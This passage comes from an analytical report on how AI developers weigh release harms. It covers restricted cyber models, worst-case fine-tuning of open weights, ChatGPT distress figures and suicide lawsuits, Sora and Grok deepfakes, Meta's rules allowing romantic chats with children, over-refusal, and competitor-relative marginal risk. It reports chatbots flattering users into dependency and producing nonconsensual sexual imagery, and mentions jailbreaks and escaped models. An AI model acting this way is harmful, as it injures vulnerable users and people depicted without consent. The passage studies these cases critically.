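OpenAI also announced restricted models in the same month as Project Glasswing. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, for security work, and GPT-Rosalind only to customers it had approved. In an article reposted on Currier's ethics blog, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said he thought developers were restricting their most capable models because they were "genuinely worried". According to the article, it was unclear why OpenAI had restricted GPT-Rosalind. A company spokesperson said that vetting lets OpenAI give more capable systems to verified users sooner. Anthropic had presented its restriction mainly as a way to hold a model back, but the two explanations are compatible, because a company that can offer a model to approved users has less reason to rush it out to everyone else.

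Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was also open only to selected users at first, in October 2026. This alone does not show that Google feared some harm, because companies also limit access when they are short of computing power or want a few customers to find the bugs. Anthropic filtered dangerous requests to Fable 5 for safety, but it planned to drop the model from its standard subscriptions after two weeks because it might not have enough capacity. A restriction helps to justify a release only if the company connects it to a harm it foresaw and explains how the restriction reduces that harm.

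### Who benefits from a restriction?

Restricted access gives a valuable tool to people who are already powerful. Most of Anthropic's launch partners were among the largest companies in the world, and two of them, Amazon and Google, are also major investors in Anthropic. The developer gains even more power, because it decides who gets the model and can also use it. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic could have exploited the flaws it found, and credited it for refusing. He also worried that the US government might try to take over the model's abilities for attacks. By June, Anthropic was coordinating with the government over which partners could have Mythos 5, so a hospital network in another country might have to wait for Washington's approval before it could use the model to defend itself.

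Anthropic could reply that it chose organisations for how many people depend on them. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a dentist with one computer benefits without applying for access. This reply works for widely shared software but not for a small company that writes its own. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. By June it had admitted or invited roughly 200 organisations, or at most about one for every thousand it expects to need them. The three tiers it introduced in October let security teams apply for the access that suits their work, which should help smaller teams if the vetting is quick and cheap.

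A different objection is that restriction only postpones the harm. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. But a delay helps a lot if defenders use it well. The programmer Simon Willison, who did not have access to Mythos Preview, called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

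How much the extra time helps depends on how fast people fix flaws. Suppose the partners know of 10,000 serious flaws and can fix 1,000 a month. Criminals with the same abilities in April could have used nearly all of them, but after ten months the defenders may have fixed every one. Anthropic could release Fable 5 in June and still give defenders more time, because the filters were supposed to keep the model's hacking abilities from the public.

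In practice, new models will find flaws that Mythos missed, and a fix protects only people who install it. Anthropic's offer to help partners write and test fixes is therefore as important as the restriction. The delay would have achieved little if the partners had only found more flaws without fixing them.

### When a release cannot be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these options. Even vetting recipients can easily fail. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, partly to prevent misuse, but somebody posted them online within about a week.

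Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes the work. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of skill and computing power, and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges that required writing and running code.

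They then compared these versions with other models. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, an OpenAI model the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. It might have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance their most dangerous abilities. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

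This was a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, since attackers can remove the refusals. Releasing open weights also requires a different argument. OpenAI could not rely on safeguards for gpt-oss the way it did for GPT-5 that month, so it had to show that gpt-oss was not capable enough to need them.

In its test, OpenAI estimated the worst that a skilled team could do with the model in 2025, but the weights will remain available after that. Somebody in 2028 may have better training methods, better data and more capable software to connect the model to. An estimate of the worst case for a permanent release should therefore leave a wide margin for future improvements. The tested model was somewhat worse than o3, which leaves some margin, but it is hard to say how many years of progress that covers.

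Some Chinese developers of open-weight models used worldwide have also described the misuse they foresee. In a paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek warned that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, that the model's better reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that further training could undo its protections. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of an older version of GPT-4o, and said it was much better with an external risk control system, which people who download the weights don't have to use. DeepSeek had released R1 eight months before the paper, so most users already had the model when the warning came. The paper describes the danger frankly but doesn't argue that the benefits of open weights outweigh it.

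The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also publishes open models, came closer to setting a rule. In July 2025, it and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark intolerable risks. Such a rule matters more for open weights than for a model like Fable 5, because a developer of open weights can apply it only once, before releasing them.

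If a company builds an open-weight model that can hack as well as Mythos, it won't be able to copy what Anthropic did with Fable 5. It could still offer the model as a filtered service for some months, give defenders early access, and decide whether to release the weights after seeing how people try to misuse the model. Users who need to run the model on their own machines would have to wait, as they did for the full version of GPT-2.

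## How do developers weigh harms that are frequent but not catastrophic?

Many customers come for conversation or picture editing, so developers can't keep these from most people as they can a hacking tool, which most people don't need. The harms that come with these everyday uses mostly fall outside the companies' safety frameworks, but developers still decide how much of this harm to accept. The evidence of how they decide is scattered across test results, product settings, court filings and an internal Meta rulebook that reached the press.

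### How many ChatGPT users are at risk?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. It also reports how often answers from two versions of GPT-5, released on 15 August and 3 October 2025, met OpenAI's standard in difficult test conversations.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | August score | October score |
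|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. Some people show more than one of these signs.

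The table counts people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of them would have been suicidal even if they had never used a chatbot, and some may have found help through one. But the estimates show that since October 2025 at the latest, OpenAI has expected more than a million people a week to raise suicide with ChatGPT. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. The same share of 900 million would be 1.35 million people.

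### Why the test scores can't be multiplied by the number of users

To estimate the harm, an outsider would need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress. OpenAI has not published that rate, but it estimates that the October update cut bad responses about self-harm and suicide by 65% in real use. If one in 100 at-risk users had been getting a bad response, the number would have fallen from 12,000 a week to 4,200, but if it had been one in ten, the number would have fallen from 120,000 to 42,000.

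OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The October model's 9% failure rate on the suicide tests therefore can't be multiplied by 1.2 million people a week to conclude that 108,000 of them received bad answers.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 real conversations about suicide is as hard as the ones in the test, and that each at-risk user has one such conversation a week. If the model fails on 9% of the hard conversations and 0.1% of the others, it fails on about 0.11% overall, which affects roughly 1,300 people a week. If it instead fails on 2% of the others, the total is about 24,000. The test score is 91% in both cases, so an outsider can infer almost nothing about the total from it.

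The real failure rate could be higher than the test rate if the tests leave out something that goes wrong in practice. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", and it listed long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening. It has since built tests for long conversations and estimates that its models are more than 95% reliable on them.

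The comparison between August and October may also overstate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The August model was therefore likely to score poorly, and a new model could have scored better just by making different mistakes, even if it was no better overall. The improvement is still probably real, because bad responses also fell in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared responses in hard conversations about suicide also found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. However, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so it is somewhat uncertain what counts as a good response.

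OpenAI launched the August model before its tests for emotional reliance and for psychosis and mania existed. When it ran them afterwards, the model scored 27% on one. OpenAI has since added both subjects to its standard tests for future releases, but it has not said what score a model must reach.

### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

Several families blame chatbots for particular deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets customers talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

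Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. The filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed *Garcia*, and the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Because of the settlement, no jury considered whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

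Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, has not settled. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other things. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety.

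OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family's original complaint quoted his chats selectively. Much of what both sides say could be true. If ChatGPT kept telling Adam to seek help while his messages showed that he was getting worse, the dispute is partly about whether OpenAI should have designed it to respond differently by then.

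*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's filing also blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. Defence lawyers often list every argument they might need, so this may not be OpenAI's considered view of what it foresaw. But "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with the filing's argument that OpenAI's terms of use forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, because a company would be unlikely to ban a use it could not foresee. A month before the filing, OpenAI had also published an estimate that such conversations happen on a huge scale, although Adam had died before OpenAI made it.

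California has coordinated *Raine* and similar cases in one proceeding in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes the plaintiffs' summary of the first eight cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The judge who coordinated the cases also paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to the order on the plaintiffs' petition (*Order Re*, 2026). A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, the judge in that case refused to dismiss or pause it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling addressed whether the case should wait for the state courts, not whether ChatGPT was to blame.

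Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to build dependency. A state could win by showing that OpenAI misled parents about risks it knew of, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. All of these claims remain allegations, and no verdict had been reported by mid-October.

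### What OpenAI foresaw about Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model, with a social app in September 2025. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) named the "nonconsensual use of likeness" as a risk from the start. The main safeguard, a feature called cameos, let users upload their own face and choose who could make videos with it. OpenAI also blocked videos of public figures and of anyone else who had not opted in, refused uploaded photos of realistic-looking people, and invited only a limited number of users at first.

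In tests reported in the card, the filters that checked finished videos stopped 98.4% of sexual videos that used a real person's likeness and let through 97.6% of harmless ones. OpenAI conceded that some violations might still get past its safeguards.

A 98.4% block rate gives less protection than it appears to, because a person can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1.6% chance of success, someone who tries 50 versions of a request has about a 55% chance of getting at least one video through. The tests used adversarial prompts, so 1.6% would be a bad estimate for all Sora users. It is a more reasonable estimate for the few who try to beat the filters, although they may be more or less skilled than OpenAI's testers.

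Some users got around the limits within hours of the launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that nonconsensual images and realistic deepfakes then spread. OpenAI cracked down on videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's presenter Mister Rogers only after their families and an actors' union protested. All three men are dead, so the rule against depicting public figures evidently either did not cover dead people or failed to stop the videos.

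The journalist Katie Notopoulos found a problem that the block rate would not show. She had let anyone use her face through her cameo, and a stranger made a video that showed her pregnant. The stranger's whole profile consisted of women with pregnant bellies, and she recognised it as fetish content, which she had not agreed to. Willison, in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, doubts that any filter could protect people from this, given how many fetishes there are. A filter for nudity would pass such a video as harmless, and so would a test that uses the same definition.

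OpenAI foresaw the misuse of people's faces in Sora 2, took real precautions, and released the model, which people then misused in that way. In de Zwart and Pomorska's terms, most of the harm was a trade-off. The campaign group Public Citizen alleged "a reckless disregard for product safety" in its November 2025 *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model*. The precautions are hard to reconcile with recklessness, but OpenAI never published an argument that the videos were worth the remaining harm.

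OpenAI later loosened one of the precautions. Previously, the person in the video had to give permission. After the change, users could upload photos of family and friends if they confirmed that those people had consented, according to SecurityBrief UK, though OpenAI moderated these videos more strictly. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) dates its description of Sora's safety measures to 23 March 2026, the day before OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. OpenAI told Engadget that its reasons were focus and the demand for computing power (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, adds that the app had not earned enough to justify its computing costs. OpenAI did not give harm to the people in the videos as a reason for closing the app.

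OpenAI continues to release image models with the same kind of warning. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) predicts that, without safeguards, greater realism could allow "more convincing deepfakes", including sexual ones. In OpenAI's tests, 0.52% of prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images succeeded with the main new model, compared with 2.07% with the previous one. These percentages are consistent with one success in 193 prompts for the new model and four for the old. With so few successes, the new model's true failure rate on such prompts could be close to 3%, and OpenAI notes that the difference between the models is not statistically significant.

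### What xAI knew about Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs other people had posted. Grok posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

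xAI had reason to expect something like this. Its own acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people. In August 2025 The Verge had reported that the "spicy" setting of Grok's video tool produced topless videos of Taylor Swift for a reporter who had not asked for nudity. That was a different tool, and a press report doesn't prove what xAI's managers believed. But by then the company was selling sexual content as a feature, and it had public evidence that the feature could be turned on real women.

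Once the images began to spread, xAI would have found it much harder to claim ignorance, because they were appearing on a website it owned. Reuters reported that in early January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded with laughing emojis to edited pictures of famous people in bikinis. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its site to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify but left the tools available to anyone who would pay. About a week later, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

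Musk said in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that Grok refused illegal requests. X warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. In these replies, Musk and X blamed users, as developers often do in cases of misuse, but didn't explain why X took more than a week to impose a restriction that was evidently within its power. The replies also didn't cover images of adult women in bikinis, which may be legal in some places but still humiliate the women.

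Women who say that Grok made sexual deepfakes of them have brought a proposed class action against xAI. In September 2026 a federal judge in California declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. If xAI has to hand over internal documents, they may show what its staff expected before the launch. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's warnings about Sora with what happened, but they have to reconstruct what xAI foresaw about Grok from news reports and Musk's posts.

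### What Meta's rulebook allowed

In August 2025 Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages containing guidelines for staff and contractors on what Meta's chatbots were allowed to do. The guidelines classed engaging a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation as acceptable, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

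Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted Meta's policies, and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta declined to show Reuters the revised document. Later that month, the company said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

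It is strange that so many people approved this mistake, because someone had thought about romantic conversations with children carefully enough to set a cutoff at age 13. The document did warn that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the people who wrote it may have seen it as a minimum standard rather than a description of what Meta wanted. But a minimum standard determines which harms a company will tolerate, and this one allowed these conversations.

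Meta foresaw that its chatbots would flirt with children and decided to allow it, though it need not have wanted to hurt them. It is unknown whether anyone there considered the damage to a lonely 14-year-old. The document states the rule but not why Meta adopted it or how many children it affected. Reuters also reported, citing people who had worked on the chatbots, that Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made them boring. If he did, a desire for engagement is a plausible explanation for the rule.

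Every failure rate in this field is limited by the policy it is measured against. OpenAI, for example, counts an answer as a failure when it breaks OpenAI's own policy. If Meta had tested its chatbots against the August rulebook, a chatbot that romanced a 14-year-old would have passed, and the published failure rate might have been zero.

### The harm of refusing too much

When critics demand stricter safeguards, companies reply that refusals also hurt people. A teenager who wants to talk about a friend's suicide may have nobody else to ask, and a novelist may need to write about one. A chatbot that ended the conversation at every mention of death would avoid some terrible failures but leave many people without help.

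This problem is worse because real danger is rare. OpenAI compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and about eight million by mistake, so about seven in eight warnings would be false.

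Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a warning. If ChatGPT shows the number of a crisis line, eight million people lose a few seconds. If it locks their accounts or calls the police, the mistakes do serious harm. A developer should therefore choose the detector and the response together, since a drastic response requires much better evidence than a gentle one.

OpenAI has used safeguards of different strengths. It trains its models to give partial answers where a full one could be unsafe, and it alerts parents to possible danger if their accounts are linked to their children's. In 2026 it also enabled ChatGPT to consider risk that builds up over several conversations. OpenAI tested the effect on ordinary chats and found no meaningful difference in which answers users preferred. When a safeguard affects ordinary use so little, concern about refusing too much is not a reason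 to leave it out.

Withdrawing a product can also hurt people. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. Nolan reported that even lawyers for families suing the company worried about how suddenly losing access would affect teenagers who had become dependent on the chats. Because the company had helped create that dependency, the risk to these teenagers justifies winding the chats down carefully but doesn't justify continuing to offer them to new children.

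### What else goes on the scales?

In September 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI's principles conflict. He said the company would generally treat adults as adults, but would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. For instance, an adult could get help with a story about suicide, but a teenager could not. A month later, he said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT fairly restrictive because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems.

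This order of priorities is sensible, and few people would want a company to read every adult's conversations to try to prevent a tragedy. But it depends on knowing who is an adult. Under it, freedom is also mainly a reason to restrict adults less, although an adult in a manic episode may not be choosing freely in the ordinary sense. Three of the five people whose deaths are part of the first coordinated cases were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

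Companies say much less about engagement and revenue. OpenAI launched Sora to capture attention, and potentially advertising money, according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune he expects to prove that rushing out a dangerous version of ChatGPT added hundreds of billions of dollars to OpenAI's value, though this is an advocate's prediction. Still, a company that earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer has a reason to be slow to notice when some of them talk to it too much. The GPT-4o flattery case suggests that good engagement figures can outweigh a vague warning.

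The people harmed are often not the people who benefit. A suicidal ChatGPT user might at least have gained something from the conversation. A woman whose photograph was edited with Grok to undress her gained nothing and may never have used the product, and the same is true of a mother whose son killed her. Subtracting the distress of the women in the pictures from everyone's total enjoyment of an image tool would hide this difference.

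General benefits can hide whether a particular use of AI is justified. OpenAI opened its February 2026 update on the lawsuits by describing how ChatGPT helps people learn skills and navigate healthcare systems. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family alleges that ChatGPT led him to suicide, granted in a statement published by Tech Justice Law (2026) that AI will help to cure cancer, but pointed out that none of this happens in a chat with a teenager. Whatever a court decides about his son's death, he is right about the comparison, because OpenAI could stop open-ended conversations with 15-year-olds and keep its cancer research. To justify those conversations, it needs benefits that 15-year-olds get from them, such as help with homework or somewhere to turn when they are unhappy.

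OpenAI publishes more about these harms than Meta or xAI, but only measurements and principles, without weighing one consideration against another. Anthropic does this weighing in its Risk Reports, but only for catastrophic risks. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October, the model became much better at handling distress, but its rate of false answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. Most people would accept that trade-off, if it was one. OpenAI published both results in the same document but did not discuss whether the improvement had caused the increase in false answers, or how large an increase it would have accepted.

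## Does it justify a release that others would release something similar anyway?

A developer may not need to show large benefits if it can show that the harm would have happened without its model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack, or a fake nude of a colleague, can often go to another company, so withholding one model may protect nobody. This is the argument from marginal risk, which is a difference between two probabilities:

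marginal risk = P(harm if the company releases the model) − P(harm if it does not)

If rivals would make the harm just as likely, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the marginal risk is close to zero.

### Five similar models

Suppose Lark and four rival models have the same abilities and equally weak safeguards. Any one of them could help a terrorist group carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. Assume that the group cannot carry out the attack if none of the models is available, and has a 10% chance each year if one is. Each further model adds only 0.1 percentage points, by giving the group another set of filters to try.

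| Models available | Chance of an attack each year | Added by the latest model | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 points | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 0.1 points | 1,010 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 0.1 points | 1,020 |
| 4 | 10.3% | 0.1 points | 1,030 |
| 5 | 10.4% | 0.1 points | 1,040 |

Each company takes the other four models as given and correctly reports that its own adds 10 expected deaths a year. The five reports add up to 50 deaths, 990 fewer than the actual total of 1,040. There would be no deaths if none of the companies had released a model.

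The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total by averaging what each company adds over every order in which the five could arrive. Each company has a one in five chance of being first, so its share is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.08 points, or 208 deaths. This is a reasonable way to divide the blame, but it doesn't measure the effect of one company withdrawing its model tomorrow, which would still save only 10 lives a year.

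The company also has to be right about its rivals. If there is a 10% chance that none of them would release anything similar, Lark adds an expected 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 points, about eleven times as much as its developer claimed. Even rivals that would release something similar would often do so later. If the first rival's model would have arrived six months after Lark, releasing Lark exposes the world to an extra half-year of risk, or about 5 points.

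### When another model is not a substitute

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), lists conditions under which a company could weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without making misuse more likely. Malicious users would have to know that the rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The brief describes the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely, since one model may be good at a step where the other fails.

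The argument is weaker for other kinds of harm. If a company stops protecting suicidal users because a rival never did, its own users lose a protection they had, and more people are at risk overall. The argument is also weaker for Grok's sexualised images. Other tools for undressing women in photographs existed, but it is hard to believe that X users would have used them to make three million such images in 11 days.

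For models that might escape human control, the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks. If each of five models has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. The fifth model accounts for 0.96 percentage points of that, so its developer could not claim that it adds almost nothing. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

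### Compared with what?

Much of the current discussion of marginal risk began with open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that researchers should ask what a malicious user gains from such a model that existing technology, such as web search, doesn't already provide, and how well existing defences would cope. A model that can describe a dangerous virus adds little risk if a library book describes it just as well. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made this comparison properly. They judged the added risk from automated hacking to be low at the time, though they thought open image models had made sexual deepfakes worse. Their method is still useful, but their verdict on hacking predates Mythos Preview by two years and is weak evidence about current models.

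Since then, some developers have begun to compare their models with one another's. Williams and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but they find it unusual to measure it against competitors' models. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

A baseline that keeps moving can also hide a large increase in risk. Suppose each new model raises the chance of a successful attack by one percentage point over the best model already available, and no company will release a model that adds more than two. After ten releases the chance has risen by ten points and nobody has broken the rule. If the companies had measured from a fixed 2023 baseline, the third release would have broken it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this "risk creep".

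Some rules avoid the problem by using a baseline from a fixed date. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capability compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing a team that has the model with one that has only the best models of 2023.

Open weights are especially likely to shift the baseline against which later models are judged, because nobody can withdraw them. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it compared the model partly with what other open-weight models could already do. Once OpenAI had published the weights, the next developer could compare its own model with gpt-oss in the same way.

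### The clauses that depend on competitors

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

| Company and version | How other models count |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones |
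| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 (since replaced) | A model is a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It looks for "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools |
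| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |

The list of six does not include xAI or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose frameworks were among the thirteen, but their silence does not mean they have promised to ignore what competitors do.

Taken literally, Meta's old definition would have excused every company in the five-model example, because the attack could still happen if any one of the models were withheld. Meta's rule that it stop developing critical-risk models would therefore have stopped none of the companies, even if all five had adopted it and 1,040 deaths a year were expected. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording is milder. It affects how they measure danger and doesn't explicitly let them become less careful in response to a careless rival.

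OpenAI's clause allows this, but OpenAI says it would first "rigorously confirm" that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The clause remained in force the next year, when OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI did not justify releasing Astra by citing weaker safeguards elsewhere, though the clause could let it justify a future release that way.

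The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would find the first one hard to meet. A company can test a rival's public model, but it can't see the rival's internal monitoring or all of its training. Anthropic needed more time to work out whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and judging another company's model would presumably be harder. The promise to stay more protective also lets OpenAI lower its standards when a rival does. If the least careful developer removes a safeguard, OpenAI could remove one too and still be the more careful of the two.

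### What Anthropic now says about its competitors

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act if it used the exception.

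The 2026 policy makes the dependence on competitors much more prominent. Anthropic says of its recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI points out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will add more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

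The policy also has the best protection in any of these frameworks against using a small marginal risk to obscure a large total risk. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk others already pose. If the absolute risk across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. OpenAI's clause requires the company to announce the change publicly but not to state the total risk.

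Anthropic has not had to rely on this argument so far. In February, it judged the risk from novel weapons to be low on both measures, and its policy says that the situation in which careful developers pause while careless ones move ahead "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic also commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

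The most likely situation falls between these two. Suppose one competitor is six months behind and nobody outside that company knows how careful it is. Anthropic then has neither a secure lead nor proof that everyone else is safe, so neither commitment requires it to wait, though it might still choose to. A lead in hacking or biology alone would not trigger either commitment.

### Does a release speed up the others?

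The subtraction at the start of this section treats rivals' plans as fixed, but a leading developer can change them. Anthropic admits that it may be helping others, who may not have comparable safeguards, to build powerful models sooner. Rivals can train their own systems on the answers of Anthropic's models (distillation), or work out its methods from leaks and by studying the models. Its commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry and encourages suppliers to make more computer chips. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

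Suppose a rival model carries a 10% annual risk of an attack, and Lark's success brings its release forward by three months. Lark's developer has then added about 2.5 percentage points of risk, even if nobody ever misuses Lark. A company that leaves this out of its marginal risk estimate ignores that it partly caused the rival's earlier release.

Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI makes the world more or less safe, and gives three reasons on each side. Speeding it up might make the world less safe because researchers would have less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, developers would have less time to improve their safeguards by trial and error, and the rest of society would have less time to adapt or pass laws.

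On the other side, Anthropic argues that speed may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. It may also make it more likely that very advanced AI comes from something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And if advanced AI arrives before computer chips become extremely plentiful, less hardware will be available for a sudden jump in capability.

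Two of these three reasons fit badly with Anthropic's own account. Anthropic can't preserve a lead by speeding everyone up equally, and it has warned that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. If so, a new Claude model may narrow the gap with foreign competitors. Anthropic also says it accelerates the field partly by increasing the supply of computing power, which weakens the argument about scarce chips. The point about training methods is harder to judge, because nobody knows what methods a slower industry would have used. The arguments for delay seem stronger the more companies would use the extra time for safety work rather than for building larger data centres.

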